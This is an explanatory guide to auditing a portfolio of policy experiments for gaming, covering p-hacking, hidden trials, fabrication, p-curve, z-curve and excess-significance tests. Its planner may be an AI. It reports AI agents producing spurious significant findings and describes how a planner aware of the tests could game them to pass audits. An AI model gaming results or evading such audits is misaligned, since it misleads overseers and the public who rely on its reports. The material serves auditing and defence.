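# Detecting gamed results across a planner's portfolio of experiments

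## How a planner can game a set of experiments, and what an auditor can see

A policy experiment usually applies a policy to a random half of a group of people and compares them with the other half. Institutions that run many such experiments often report the results themselves, and their budgets and reputations depend on what they report. An auditor examines the whole set of experiments to check whether someone distorted the results. The methods come mainly from medicine, economics and psychology, where researchers face a similar temptation because journals prefer striking findings.

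The planner is whoever designs, analyses and reports on the experiments. It may be a public body or an AI system. The auditor is whoever checks the planner's reports without having run the experiments. The portfolio is every experiment the planner has run, including those it never reported.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, assembled 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest US "nudge units", government teams that test small changes to things like letters and reminders. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points in the nudge units' trials, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. Someone who read only the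 journals would have thought nudges were about six times as effective as the fuller record suggests.

### One small trial

Suppose a city wants to know whether a weekly phone call from a volunteer makes older residents more satisfied with their lives. It recruits 400 people and randomly picks 200 of them to get the calls. Three months later everyone rates their life from 0 to 10, and the group that got the calls averages 0.5 points higher.

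The true effect is what the city would find with unlimited data and honest analysis. The 0.5 is an estimate of it, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically differ from the true effect by chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error here is 2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme, in either direction, if the true effect were zero. For t = 2.5, it is about 0.012. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which is equivalent to a t-statistic beyond about 1.96 in either direction.

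Now suppose the calls do help, by 0.3 points. If the trial were repeated many times, the t-statistics would scatter around 1.5, and only about 32% of them would be significant. This percentage is the trial's power. To raise it to 80%, a common target, the city would need around 1,400 people instead of 400. Honest planners who run small trials will therefore often get insignificant results, even when their policies work.

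In the running example, a planner runs 200 trials of this sort, each testing a different policy meant to raise wellbeing. It games 20 trials and analyses the other 180 honestly. Based on the results, it adopts 40 policies. The auditor does not know which trials the planner gamed or how many.

These numbers are somewhat large but plausible. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed 30 US cities that ran 73 trials with a national nudge unit and found that the cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, compared with 20% here. But the strength of the results barely predicted adoption, and the best predictor was whether the trial had modified a communication the city already sent. The imaginary planner relies more on its results than those cities did, so it has more reason to tamper with them.

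### Forms of gaming

A planner can game a set of experiments by leaving unfavorable results out of its report. It can repeat a trial on new people until one attempt succeeds, then report only that success, and every number in the report will be correct. McCloskey and Michaillat (2022), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, call this repeated sampling both egregious and undetectable. An auditor who has only the reports cannot detect it, but a full list of the trials begun would reveal it.

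The planner can also search within the data of a single trial, a practice known as p-hacking. It might drop some outliers, add a control variable, or look only at women. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, catalogue twelve such strategies and separate the analyses a researcher tries from the rule for choosing which one to report. Two common rules are threshold search, in which the planner stops as soon as a result is significant, and best-of-k search, in which it runs k analyses and reports the most favourable, regardless of the threshold. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, show that threshold search is easier to detect, because it leaves a break in the distribution of p-values at 0.05, whereas best-of-k search generally shifts the whole distribution smoothly towards zero. A planner's choice of rule probably depends on its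 reward. The researcher in McCloskey and Michaillat's model earns the same for any significant result and so stops at the first one, but a planner whose reward grew with the size of the reported effect would have reason to keep looking.

Outcome switching means reporting a different main outcome from the one registered before the experiment. For example, the city registers life satisfaction as its main outcome, finds no effect, and instead reports that the calls reduced loneliness. Statistically, this is another way of searching for a positive result, but here the report contradicts the dated registration.

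A planner can also leave the estimate alone and understate its standard error. Standard errors depend on judgement calls, such as whether to count residents of the same building as independent observations, and some choices make them smaller. If the planner halves the standard error, the t-statistic doubles, so a result that should have t = 0.98 reaches the significance threshold of 1.96. When the true effect is zero, the result then appears significant about 33% of the time instead of 5%. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) works through this case.

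All of this starts from real data, so a searcher can only choose among the p-values that the data happen to offer, as Elliott and colleagues note. Fabrication removes that limit. The *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* gives the example of ivermectin, which several systematic reviews credited with reducing deaths from COVID-19. The reviews had included trials that appear to have been partly or wholly invented, including one whose spreadsheet contained repeating blocks of data. Without those trials, the clear benefit disappeared.

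Finally, the planner can raise a measure without improving what it is meant to track. For instance, it could have its volunteers coach residents to give higher ratings. The data would be real and the analysis honest, but the residents would be no happier.

Selective reporting means using any rule that makes the report depend on how the result came out. It includes unreported trials and every kind of search, but not fabrication or coaching. Its varieties can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, Elliott and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, the distribution of p-values is not generally enough to distinguish p-hacking from the suppression of whole studies.

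P-hacking and publication bias also interact, which complicates simple remedies. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models a researcher who can search through analyses in two ways while journals favour some results over others. In the model, banning "fast" search, where p-values change a lot from one analysis to the next, always reduces publication bias, but banning "slow" search, where they change only a little, increases it once publication is selective enough. So an auditor who stops minor adjustments but not the suppression of trials cannot assume that the reported record has become more accurate.

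### How much a search buys

When the true effect is zero, an honestly run test still gives a significant result 5% of the time. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With k tests, it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. These figures count significant results in either direction. If the planner can use only results that favour the policy, each test has a 2.5% chance of producing one, and the chance of getting at least one from eight tests is about 18%.

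In the running example, suppose none of the 20 policies has any effect and the planner makes eight independent tries in each of the 20 gamed trials. About seven trials come out significant, where honest analysis would have given one. That is a large distortion, but far short of 20 successes out of 20. To have a 95% chance of a significant result in each trial, the planner would need 59 independent tries per trial.

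A planner's tries are seldom independent, so they produce fewer false positives than the same number of independent tries would. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 samples with no true effect for each of several common practices. Testing two correlated outcomes and their average gave false positives 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. Adding ten people per group when the first twenty per group gave no significant result produced a rate of 7.7%, and running three conditions and choosing which to compare produced 12.6%. Combining all three practices with some freedom in controlling for gender raised the rate to 60.7%, about the same as eighteen independent tests, though none of the four would have looked strange in a paper of the time.

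The labour of running each analysis used to limit how many a researcher tried. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents fit 100 statistical models each before choosing one to report, and a run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Agents may also use that freedom to hunt for significance. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects, and the agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.

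If a planner adopts the policy whenever any of the eight tests is significant, the relevant error rate for an auditor is 34%. Whatever the planner writes in the report, it is acting on the joint claim that at least one of the eight effects is real, and the 34% applies to that claim. Each test still has a 5% error rate for its own narrow hypothesis. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) therefore argues that whether search inflates the error rate depends on which hypothesis the search is supposed to test.

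### Why one trial tells little and many tell more

Suppose the phone-call trial is one of the gamed ones and its report gives t = 2.1. The auditor can't tell from the report that the trial was gamed, because the policy is plausible, the method is standard, and honest trials often produce such a result.

Expert reviewers catch less than one would hope when they read a single report. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing prior beliefs, on four disputed topics such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, but an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports (86%). A majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields passed 31 of the 40 reports they saw (78%). Each analysis was defensible on its own, but a reader of one report cannot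 see the other analyses the agent could have chosen.

Reanalysing the data recovers some of that. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a published paper whose result passes the 5% threshold under only one of several ways to define the sample, the one its authors used. It rightly does not infer selective reporting or intent from this, since some honest authors will choose such a definition by chance.

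Gamed results are much harder to attribute to chance over many trials. If 20 useless policies went through honest trials, seven or more significant results would turn up in only about one in 30,000 such sets. But to use this calculation, the auditor would need to know that the 20 policies are useless and which 20 they are. In practice, the gamed trials are mixed in with 180 honest ones. If each honest trial has a one-in-five chance of significance, the honest trials produce an average of 36 successes, give or take about five. Gaming adds only six more, which is close to that normal variation, so a simple count of successes will not reveal it.

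An auditor can avoid having to estimate unknown true effects by pooling a quantity whose distribution under honest conduct is known in advance. In 2012 the British anaesthesiologist John Carlisle examined baseline data, meaning the characteristics of patients before treatment, across the trials of a single researcher. Under proper randomisation, baseline differences between groups are due only to chance. The pooled differences were highly unlikely to have arisen that way, and the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. Outcomes are harder to audit this way because some policies work and others don't, and nobody knows the proportion beforehand.

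### What the auditor may hold

How far an audit can get depends mostly on access. The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

| What the auditor holds | What it makes visible | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reported statistics only | Odd patterns across p-values and t-statistics | P-curve analysis, tests for excess significance, tests on the full distribution |
| List of all trials begun, with planned outcomes | Missing trials, switched outcomes | Comparison of registry and reports |
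| Raw data | Fragile analyses, signs of fabrication | Reanalysis |
| Ability to run new trials | A fresh estimate of a policy's effect | Unannounced replication |
| Control of a group the planner cannot touch | Whether the planner's claims hold outside its reach | Holdout audit |
| Ability to rerun the planner | What it would have reported had the data come out differently | Replay |

Access to raw data can greatly increase how much false data an auditor finds. Carlisle later assessed trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. The *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports that where he had data on individual patients, he judged that 44% of the trials contained false data and 26% were entirely fabricated. Where he had only summary tables, Medical Brief reports, he judged 2% of the trials flawed and 1% wholly untrustworthy, a category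 he called zombies. Trials were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so some of the gap may reflect which trials came with patient data. Even so, he probably missed most of the problems in the trials where he had only summary tables.

The order in the table is not strict. An auditor can rerun the planner only when the planner, or at least its analyst, is software. Gunsilius and colleagues can reset an AI agent and give it resampled data, which isn't possible with a government ministry. Even then, a rerun doesn't show whether the phone calls made anyone happier. To learn that, the auditor needs evidence from people, preferably ones the planner cannot coach.

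### Three questions and two kinds of error

An auditor may ask whether the planner gamed its results, whether any real effect remains after allowing for gaming, or how far the reported effects exaggerate the true ones. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one may not settle the others. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used text-mining to look for p-hacking throughout science and concluded that it was widespread but that its effect seemed weak relative to the real effects under study. The same could easily be true of the running example, with 20 bad trials in a portfolio full of policies that work.

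Exaggeration is the hardest of the three to measure. Faridani proves that an auditor cannot bound it from reported t-statistics alone without assuming a particular form of selection. Honest planners exaggerate too, because anyone who picks the 40 best-looking results out of 200 will, on average, pick trials that were lucky as well as policies that were good. This overstatement is called the winner's curse. If the 40 adopted policies do worse when they are tried again, that alone is not evidence of gaming.

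An audit for gaming can raise a false alarm by flagging honest work, or miss by passing gamed work. Suppose a test caught 80% of gamed trials and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, which would be very good. Applied to each of the 200 trials, it would flag 16 of the 20 gamed trials and 9 of the 180 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged trials would be honest. An auditor can also search through tests for a positive result, just as a planner can. Eight independent tests at the 5% level, run on an honest planner, have a 34% chance of raising at least one false alarm, so the auditor should choose the tests and their significance level before looking at the reports.

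An auditor can correctly flag a result without knowing what caused the problem. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a reassessment of trials in spine surgery, argues that published data can show errors or patterns inconsistent with randomisation, but only an investigation can separate honest mistakes from fraud. The same caution applies to signs that researchers searched through analyses for a significant result. Simmons and colleagues attribute much of this searching to researchers who face an ambiguous choice, want a significant result and persuade themselves that the convenient option is right.

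Audits that miss gaming deserve at least as much attention, because a planner will want to cite a passed audit as proof of honesty. Faridani shows that when true effects vary across a range of values, as they would across 200 different policies, a small amount of selection looks almost exactly like a slightly different mix of true effects. No test based on reported t-statistics can reliably tell the two apart unless the gaming is large relative to sampling noise. A pass in a portfolio this varied is therefore only weak evidence that the planner was honest.

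## P-curve analysis: whether the significant results contain any real effect

P-curve analysis tests whether a set of significant results contains any real effects when someone may have hidden the failures. *P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) introduced it for scientific literatures, but an auditor needs only the reported p-values to use it on a planner's portfolio.

P-curve analysis excludes p-values above 0.05. A planner that hides failures reports an unknown share of them, so the insignificant results in its report are a poor sample of what it found. It has much less reason to hide successes, so the auditor can hope to see nearly all of them. The auditor then looks at how their p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05.

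### Why real effects bend the curve

If a policy has no effect and the planner runs one honest test, the p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of trials, below 0.04 in 4%, and so on, by the definition of a p-value. Each band of width 0.01 therefore contains 1% of all trials, so the significant results are spread evenly across the five bands below 0.05.

A real effect pushes the t-statistics up, so the p-values gather near zero. In the phone-call trial with a true effect of 0.3 points, the t-statistics scatter around 1.5. A p-value below 0.01 requires a t-statistic beyond about 2.58, which 14% of such trials reach. Only 3% have p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. Since 32% of the trials are significant, 44% of the significant results have p-values below 0.01 and 10% have p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. With 80% power, about 74% of the significant results have p-values below 0.01. Statisticians call this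 distribution of p-values right-skewed because its long tail is on the right.

Threshold search can make the p-curve left-skewed, with more p-values near 0.05 than near zero. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated researchers who studied an effect that did not exist, starting with 20 people per group. If the result was insignificant, they added five more per group and tested again, up to 40 per group. The simulated curve was left-skewed because such a search often ends just below 0.05.

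### The calculation

The auditor first divides each significant p-value by 0.05, which gives the probability that a significant result would be at least this strong if there were no effect. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.2, because a fifth of significant p-values would be 0.01 or lower if there were no effect.

Next, the auditor converts each of these numbers to a normal score, which is the point on the standard bell curve with that much of the area to its left. A value of 0.2 becomes −0.84, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes +1.28. Strong results get negative scores and weak ones get positive scores. The auditor adds the scores and divides by the square root of their number. For k results,

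Z = [Φ⁻¹(p₁/0.05) + … + Φ⁻¹(pₖ/0.05)] / √k

where Φ⁻¹ stands for the conversion to a normal score. If every true effect is zero and nobody searched, Z itself follows the standard bell curve, and the area to its left is the combined p-value. A combined p-value below 0.05 means the curve is significantly right-skewed.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, gives two sets of five p-values that behave very differently.

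| Step | Five p-values of 0.01 | One of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 0.05 | 0.2 each | 0.00002, and 0.9 each |
| Convert to normal scores | −0.84 each | −4.11, and +1.28 each |
| Add | −4.21 | +1.02 |
| Divide by √5 | −1.88 | +0.46 |
| Combined p-value | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The first set passes, although no single result in it is remarkable. The second set fails because four results close to the threshold outweigh one that chance would produce once in a million tries.

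This way of combining p-values is called Stouffer's method, and p-curve analysis has used it since 2015. The 2014 version used Fisher's method, which adds logarithms instead of normal scores and gives the opposite result on both sets, with combined p-values of 0.097 for the first and 0.012 for the second. Fisher's method gives great weight to one very strong result, whereas Stouffer's gives more weight to several fairly strong ones. Simonsohn prefers Stouffer's because a single extreme p-value may come from a reporting error, a flawed design or fraud. An auditor has the same reason to prefer it, since a planner could not make a weak portfolio pass by inventing one very strong result, though inventing five modest ones could still work.

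A curve that isn't right-skewed may mean that there are no real effects, or just that there are too few results to tell. To distinguish these, Simonsohn and colleagues test whether the curve is even flatter than trials with 33% power would produce. The p-values 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049 aren't right-skewed, and by the 2014 method their curve is significantly flatter than 33% power would produce (p = 0.003), so the authors conclude that the set lacks evidential value. With 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, neither test is significant, so the auditor needs more results.

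One test of p-curve analysis used 20 experiments from a psychology journal that reported results only after controlling for another variable, on the suspicion that some researchers had added the control because the simpler analysis wasn't significant. The curve was significantly left-skewed. A comparison set of 20 experiments, whose articles contained no words hinting at such choices, gave a clearly right-skewed curve. So the method can detect traces of a search for significant results, at least where the search is intense and aims at the 0.05 threshold.

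The result of a p-curve analysis can depend on which p-values are included. Simmons and Simonsohn analysed 34 studies of "power posing", the claim that expansive postures change behaviour and hormone levels, and found the evidence lacking. Cuddy, Schultz and Fosse then analysed 55 studies, including the same 34, and found clear evidence of an effect. An auditor should therefore write down a rule for selecting p-values before looking at the reports. For a planner's portfolio, the natural rule is to take one p-value per trial, for the main outcome the planner registered.

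### What a pass means

A right-skewed curve indicates that at least some of the significant results reflect real effects, but it does not rule out selective reporting. Simonsohn and colleagues claim only that right skew rules out selective reporting as the "sole explanation" for the findings. BITSS's *P-Curve*, a teaching page on the method, describes p-curve analysis as a way to identify selective reporting, but notes that it will usually miss mild p-hacking when there is a real effect. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack stresses in *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026), on his blog Replication Index, that p-curve analysis does not test whether publication bias exists.

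A significant result shows only that at least one true effect is not zero, because the test's null hypothesis is that they all are. One real effect among 50 studies, an example from *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025), clearly wouldn't show that a literature is of high quality. But Morey and Davis-Stober found published articles that draw this kind of conclusion, including one on jaundice and autism that treats a pass as a "quality control stamp". They also found that 84% of the published p-curve analyses they reviewed were significant.

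A portfolio can pass the p-curve test while badly overstating its effects. Suppose all 200 of the planner's policies work, but each raises life satisfaction by only 0.2 points. The standard error is still 0.2, so the t-statistics scatter around 1, and about 34 of the 200 trials come out significant in the policy's favour. The planner publishes only those 34, whose estimated gains average 0.5 points because of the winner's curse.

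About 34% of the published p-values will lie below 0.01 and 13% between 0.04 and 0.05. A typical set gives a Z of about −2.3 and a combined p-value of about 0.01, so the portfolio passes the test. This result is correct because the effects are real. But the published gains are two and a half times the true ones, so a city that based its budget on them would get 40% of the benefit it expected.

### When the search goes past the threshold

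Left skew reveals a threshold search only if the search moves in small steps. In *p-hacking fast and slow*, Simonsohn (2020) simulated slow search, which moves in small steps, and fast search, which moves in large jumps. Each raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only the slow search's p-values bunched just below 0.05, because a large jump can land anywhere below the threshold.

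Adding people to a trial until it succeeds is also an inefficient way to cheat. In *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021), Schimmack simulated a researcher who kept adding people up to a limit of 200 and reached significance only 25% of the time. Splitting the same 200 people into 20 separate studies of ten would have given a 64% chance of at least one significant result. If the researcher reported only the successes, their p-values would form a flat curve with no left skew. A planner that wanted to use its participants efficiently would probably run many small studies and report only the successes.

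Flat curves still fail the test for real effects, so p-curve analysis handles both of these cases. Best-of-k search is more dangerous, because a planner that reports the lowest of many p-values creates right skew even when there is no real effect. The table gives the percentage of significant results in each band, assuming independent tries.

| Source of the significant results | Below 0.01 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.04–0.05 |
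|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, one analysis | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No effect, lowest of 8 p-values | 23 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| No effect, lowest of 59 p-values | 47 | 26 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| True effect of 0.3 points, one analysis, 400 people | 44 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The curve is almost flat with eight tries, and the planner would seldom pass. With 59 tries, it looks much like the curve for phone calls that work.

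In *Better P-curves* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson concluded that reporting only the smallest p-value was "a very uncommon problem", but they revised the method to guard against searches that continue somewhat below 0.05. The revision adds a "half p-curve", which uses only p-values below 0.025 and divides them by 0.025. A set now passes if the half curve has a combined p-value below 0.05, or if the full and half curves both have one below 0.1. The same three report in *Ambitious P-Hacking and P-Curve 4.0* (2016) that this rule passes 6.2% of sets in which every effect is zero and nobody searched.

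The main reason given for confidence in p-curve analysis is that pushing a p-value well below 0.05 takes many more analyses. In simulations, researchers who had already pushed a nonexistent effect below 0.05 needed nine times as many analyses to get it below 0.01. They had only 96 analyses available, and their attempts to reach the lower threshold often failed.

That is reassuring about human researchers who want a publication, but less so about a planner that gains from lower p-values and can automate the work. If the planner in the running example took the lowest of 59 independent p-values in each of its 20 gamed trials, about 19 trials would be significant. The combined p-value for those 19 would typically be about 0.0006 for the full curve and 0.06 for the half curve. Both are below 0.1, so the set would pass even though all 20 policies are useless.

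Real tries are correlated, so the planner would need far more than 59 and might run out of things to try, but with AI agents the labour is no longer an obstacle. An auditor who cannot rule out this kind of search should not treat a pass as proof that any of the effects are real.

### Objections to the test itself

Morey and Davis-Stober think the test is badly designed and recommend that people stop using it in its current form. In a September 2025 reply, Simonsohn largely accepts that the test can have the four properties they object to, but argues that these rarely matter and that their examples are too unrealistic to judge the test by. His defence depends on how often the problem cases arise by accident, but a planner that knows the test could deliberately create some of them.

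The first objection is that the test is too sensitive near the cutoff. As a p-value approaches 0.05, its normal score grows without limit, so one borderline result can cancel any amount of evidence from the rest. Morey and Davis-Stober take three studies with z-statistics (the same as t-statistics in large samples) of 4, 3.4 and 1.964. The combined p-value is 0.048. Rounding the third statistic to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198.

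Simonsohn simulated sets of about ten significant results and found that adding one with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the p-curve test's power by between 0.1% and 5%. A trial with 35% power has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of giving a p-value that close to the cutoff. The p-curve software also shows how the verdict changes as the user removes the highest p-values, so the user can see whether the verdict depends on one result.

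He seems to be right about large portfolios. Among 40 significant results, that extra p-value would move Z by only about 0.45. A borderline result also counts against the planner, so it can't help a bad portfolio pass. The software's remedy needs more care, because threshold search tends to produce the same p-values that the user would remove. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how many to drop, if any.

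Morey and Davis-Stober's second objection is that stronger evidence can make the verdict worse. A result with p = 0.054 doesn't enter the analysis, but at 0.049 it would enter and count heavily against the set. The half curve creates a second cutoff with the same problem. In one constructed example, they added a single result to 15 others and made it steadily stronger. The verdict went from fail to pass, back to fail, then to pass again.

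To see how often this might happen, Simonsohn lowered every p-value in his simulated sets by 0.001. The summary got worse in 0.2% to 2.8% of simulations, and on average it improved.

Those percentages describe honest data. A planner with an awkward result at p = 0.049 could add a control variable, report 0.054 and improve its score by presenting weaker evidence. It would lose one success each time, which limits how often the trick is worth using. But a planner with 40 successes can spare a few, so the objection still holds even though such cases are rare in random data.

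The third objection is that the test is "inadmissible", meaning that some other test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some. Morey and Davis-Stober prove this for Stouffer's method as p-curve analysis applies it to z-statistics. For example, in the set with one p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045, at least one of the five effects is almost certainly real if nobody made an error or cheated, so a test of whether all five are zero should reject that hypothesis. The loss of power is worst when a few effects are strong and the rest are zero.

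Simonsohn answers that when he and his colleagues redid the simulations from their 2014 paper with Stouffer's method, power fell by 2% at most. But those simulations gave all the studies in a set the same power, the case where Morey and Davis-Stober expect the method to do best. His better argument is that he accepted some loss of power to make the test resistant to a single extreme result. This seems sensible when the p-values come from someone who may be cheating, because with Fisher's method one fabricated p-value could make the whole portfolio appear to contain a real effect.

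The last objection is to the method's estimate of the studies' average power, which is a by-product of the analysis. The software finds the single level of power that best fits the significant results, although real studies differ in power. In an example from Morey and Davis-Stober with widely varying effects, the true average is 66%, but the estimate is 87% no matter how many studies the analyst collects. Simonsohn attributes the error to a small number of studies with power of 99% or more, not to variation as such. When he simulated studies with varied effects and sample sizes but few such outliers, the estimate was off by about 1%.

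Again, a planner could arrange what he treats as unusual. A public body can easily run trials whose outcome is never in doubt, such as whether people who get a reminder letter are more likely to recall getting one. A few of these would inflate the power estimate and undermine the main test. Suppose 20 useless policies have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so that their normal scores add up to about zero. Adding five certain successes, each with a p-value of 0.000001, brings Z to −4.1, and the set passes easily. The auditor can limit the damage by testing only the 40 policies the planner adopted, or by testing separate groups of similar policies.

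### Z-curve

Z-curve is the main alternative. Jerry Brunner and Schimmack introduced it in 2020, and Schimmack and František Bartoš later extended it. It also starts from the significant results, but it allows power to vary between studies and estimates two rates. The expected discovery rate is the share of all the trials the planner ran, including hidden ones, that should have come out significant. The expected replicability rate is the share of the significant trials that would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated them exactly. In Morey and Davis-Stober's example, the expected discovery rate is 66% and the expected replicability rate is about 81%. The second is higher because studies with higher power are more likely to be significant. Part of the gap they found therefore comes from comparing an estimate based on significant studies with an average over all studies.

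To get these rates, z-curve assumes that each trial's t-statistic scatters around a whole number from 0 to 6, where 0 means no effect. It finds the mix of those seven values that best reproduces the significant results, then calculates how many insignificant results should have accompanied them.

The discovery rate, d, also limits how many of the successes can be false. The share of false positives among significant results is at most (1/d − 1) × 0.05/0.95. This limit assumes the worst case, in which every real effect is detected and all the failures come from useless policies. In the earlier portfolio of 200 weak but real policies, d is 17%, so the limit is 26%, even though none of the successes are false.

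Bartoš and Schimmack have since extended the same quantities to standard methods for pooling studies. In *Z-Curve Plot* (2025), they simulated 300 published studies from a literature that suppressed many insignificant results. Of the published studies, 57% were significant, but the expected discovery rate under the fitted model was only 18%. The model's estimate of the number of missing studies was 868, with a 95% interval from 399 to 2,002. Such an estimate would be useful for auditing a planner's portfolio, but the wide interval shows that it is rough even with 300 studies.

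Schimmack argues on Replication Index that z-curve handles varied studies much better than p-curve analysis. He reports that p-curve's power estimate implied a 91% success rate for the replications in a large psychology project, but only 36% succeeded. Replications can fail for reasons other than low power, but the gap is very large. He also asked Claude, an AI model, whether Morey and Davis-Stober's objections apply to z-curve, and its answer was that they do not. An independent check would be more convincing, since Schimmack co-created z-curve.

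In January 2026 the statistician Erik van Zwet published a critical check of z-curve on Andrew Gelman's blog. He simulated sets of 100 studies in which a quarter had no effect and the rest had t-statistics scattered around 4. In 40 of 100 simulations, z-curve estimated that there were no null effects. Its 95% intervals for the discovery rate contained the true value only 65% of the time, while those for the replicability rate always did.

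Z-curve fails here because it estimates the number of missing failed studies from the significant results, where such studies barely appear. Twenty-five studies with no effect produce about one significant result, compared with more than 70 from the strong studies.

Bartoš largely accepted the simulation, but noted that the intervals come close to 95% coverage with 1,000 studies. He added a warning to the software for small sets. Schimmack objected that the warning was unnecessary and the scenario contrived, since the literatures he studies have a single peak near the significance threshold. He considers the intervals trustworthy with at least 50 significant results, and said that van Zwet's simulations all had fewer. But each set in this simulation had about 75, so a minimum of 50 would not have prevented the failure.

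The scenario is also plausible for a planner. Some policies work well and others do nothing, and Simonsohn used a very similar mixture in 2020 as a simple illustration of what tests of public policies might produce. Schimmack reasonably argues that z-curve may do well on literatures with a different shape. But an auditor would have to know the shape of the full portfolio to be sure that the method applied, and a planner that hides its failures also hides that shape.

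Z-curve would be unreliable for the running example in any case. The planner has about 43 significant results, fewer than even Schimmack recommends. Z-curve also treats low p-values as evidence of real effects, so if the planner had searched for the lowest ones, z-curve would give misleading results, as p-curve analysis does.

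## Tests for excess significance: whether there are more successes than the trials could produce

In the test for excess significance, an auditor compares the number of significant results in a set of trials with the number that such trials should produce. Unlike p-curve analysis, the test uses any failures the planner reports. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) introduced it in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*. In a conference abstract, *Significance-chasing bias*, they note that hidden failures, searches for a significant result and fabrication all create an excess, so an auditor cannot tell from the test which of them happened.

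### The calculation

The auditor estimates the power of each trial and adds the powers to get E, the expected number of significant results. The auditor then compares E with O, the observed number. For 20 trials with 50% power each, E is 10.

If the trials all have the same power and the planner reports them honestly, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. For n trials with power p, the probability of at least O successes is

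P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = O to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. With 20 trials at 50% power, 18 or more successes have a probability of about 0.0002, and 13 or more have a probability of about 0.13. Users of the test commonly treat anything below 0.10 as a sign of excess, so they would flag 18 successes but not 13.

The chi-square form is quicker to compute:

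X² = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E)

The auditor compares X² with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. X² is 12.8 for 18 successes and 1.8 for 13. The comparison is approximate, and with only 20 trials the error can change the conclusion. For 13 successes, it gives a one-sided probability of 0.09, just below the cutoff.

When trials differ in power, as they usually do, the exact form of the test adds up the probabilities of every combination of successes and failures that has at least O successes. If ten trials have 90% power and ten have 10%, E is 10, the same as if all twenty had 50% power, but the probability of 13 or more successes is 0.03 instead of 0.13. The documentation for *Test of Excess Significance*, a function in the widely used statistics package metafor, recommends no single form of the test, but the function uses the exact form unless the number of combinations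 exceeds a million.

Ioannidis and Trikalinos tried the test on eight meta-analyses, which pool studies of the same question. Each contained 50 or more clinical trials, and six of the eight showed a clear or possible excess. They also found an excess across ten meta-analyses of neuroleptic drugs for schizophrenia, considered together. They described the test as exploratory and warned that its result may depend on prior assumptions.

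A single question rarely has enough trials for a useful count, so *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* (Tsilidis et al., 2013) adds up O and E across many meta-analyses. An auditor could do the same across a planner's departments. If each of ten departments reports seven successes in ten trials at 50% power, no single department looks odd, because the probability of at least seven successes is 0.17. But the probability of at least 70 successes in all 100 trials is about 0.00004.

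### Where the power estimate comes from

The result depends heavily on the assumed power. If the 20 trials have 70% power instead of 50%, E rises to 14 and the probability of at least 18 successes rises from 0.0002 to 0.035. At 80% power, the probability is 0.21, which is too high to indicate an excess.

A trial's true power depends on its true effect, which nobody knows. The usual approach is to estimate an average effect from the reported results and calculate each trial's power from that. But if the planner has hidden failures or searched for successes, the average is too high, and so is the estimated power. E then rises towards O, so the test underestimates the excess.

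A dispute about "money priming", the claim that reminders of money change people's behaviour, shows how much the choice of power estimate matters. *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* examines a set of published experiments in which 86% of the results were significant. Average power was 68% when calculated from each experiment's own result, but 55% when calculated from the pooled effect. The probability of at least 17 successes in 20 trials would be 0.08 with the first figure and 0.005 with the second. Both probabilities indicate an excess, though the first is borderline, and both probably understate the excess.

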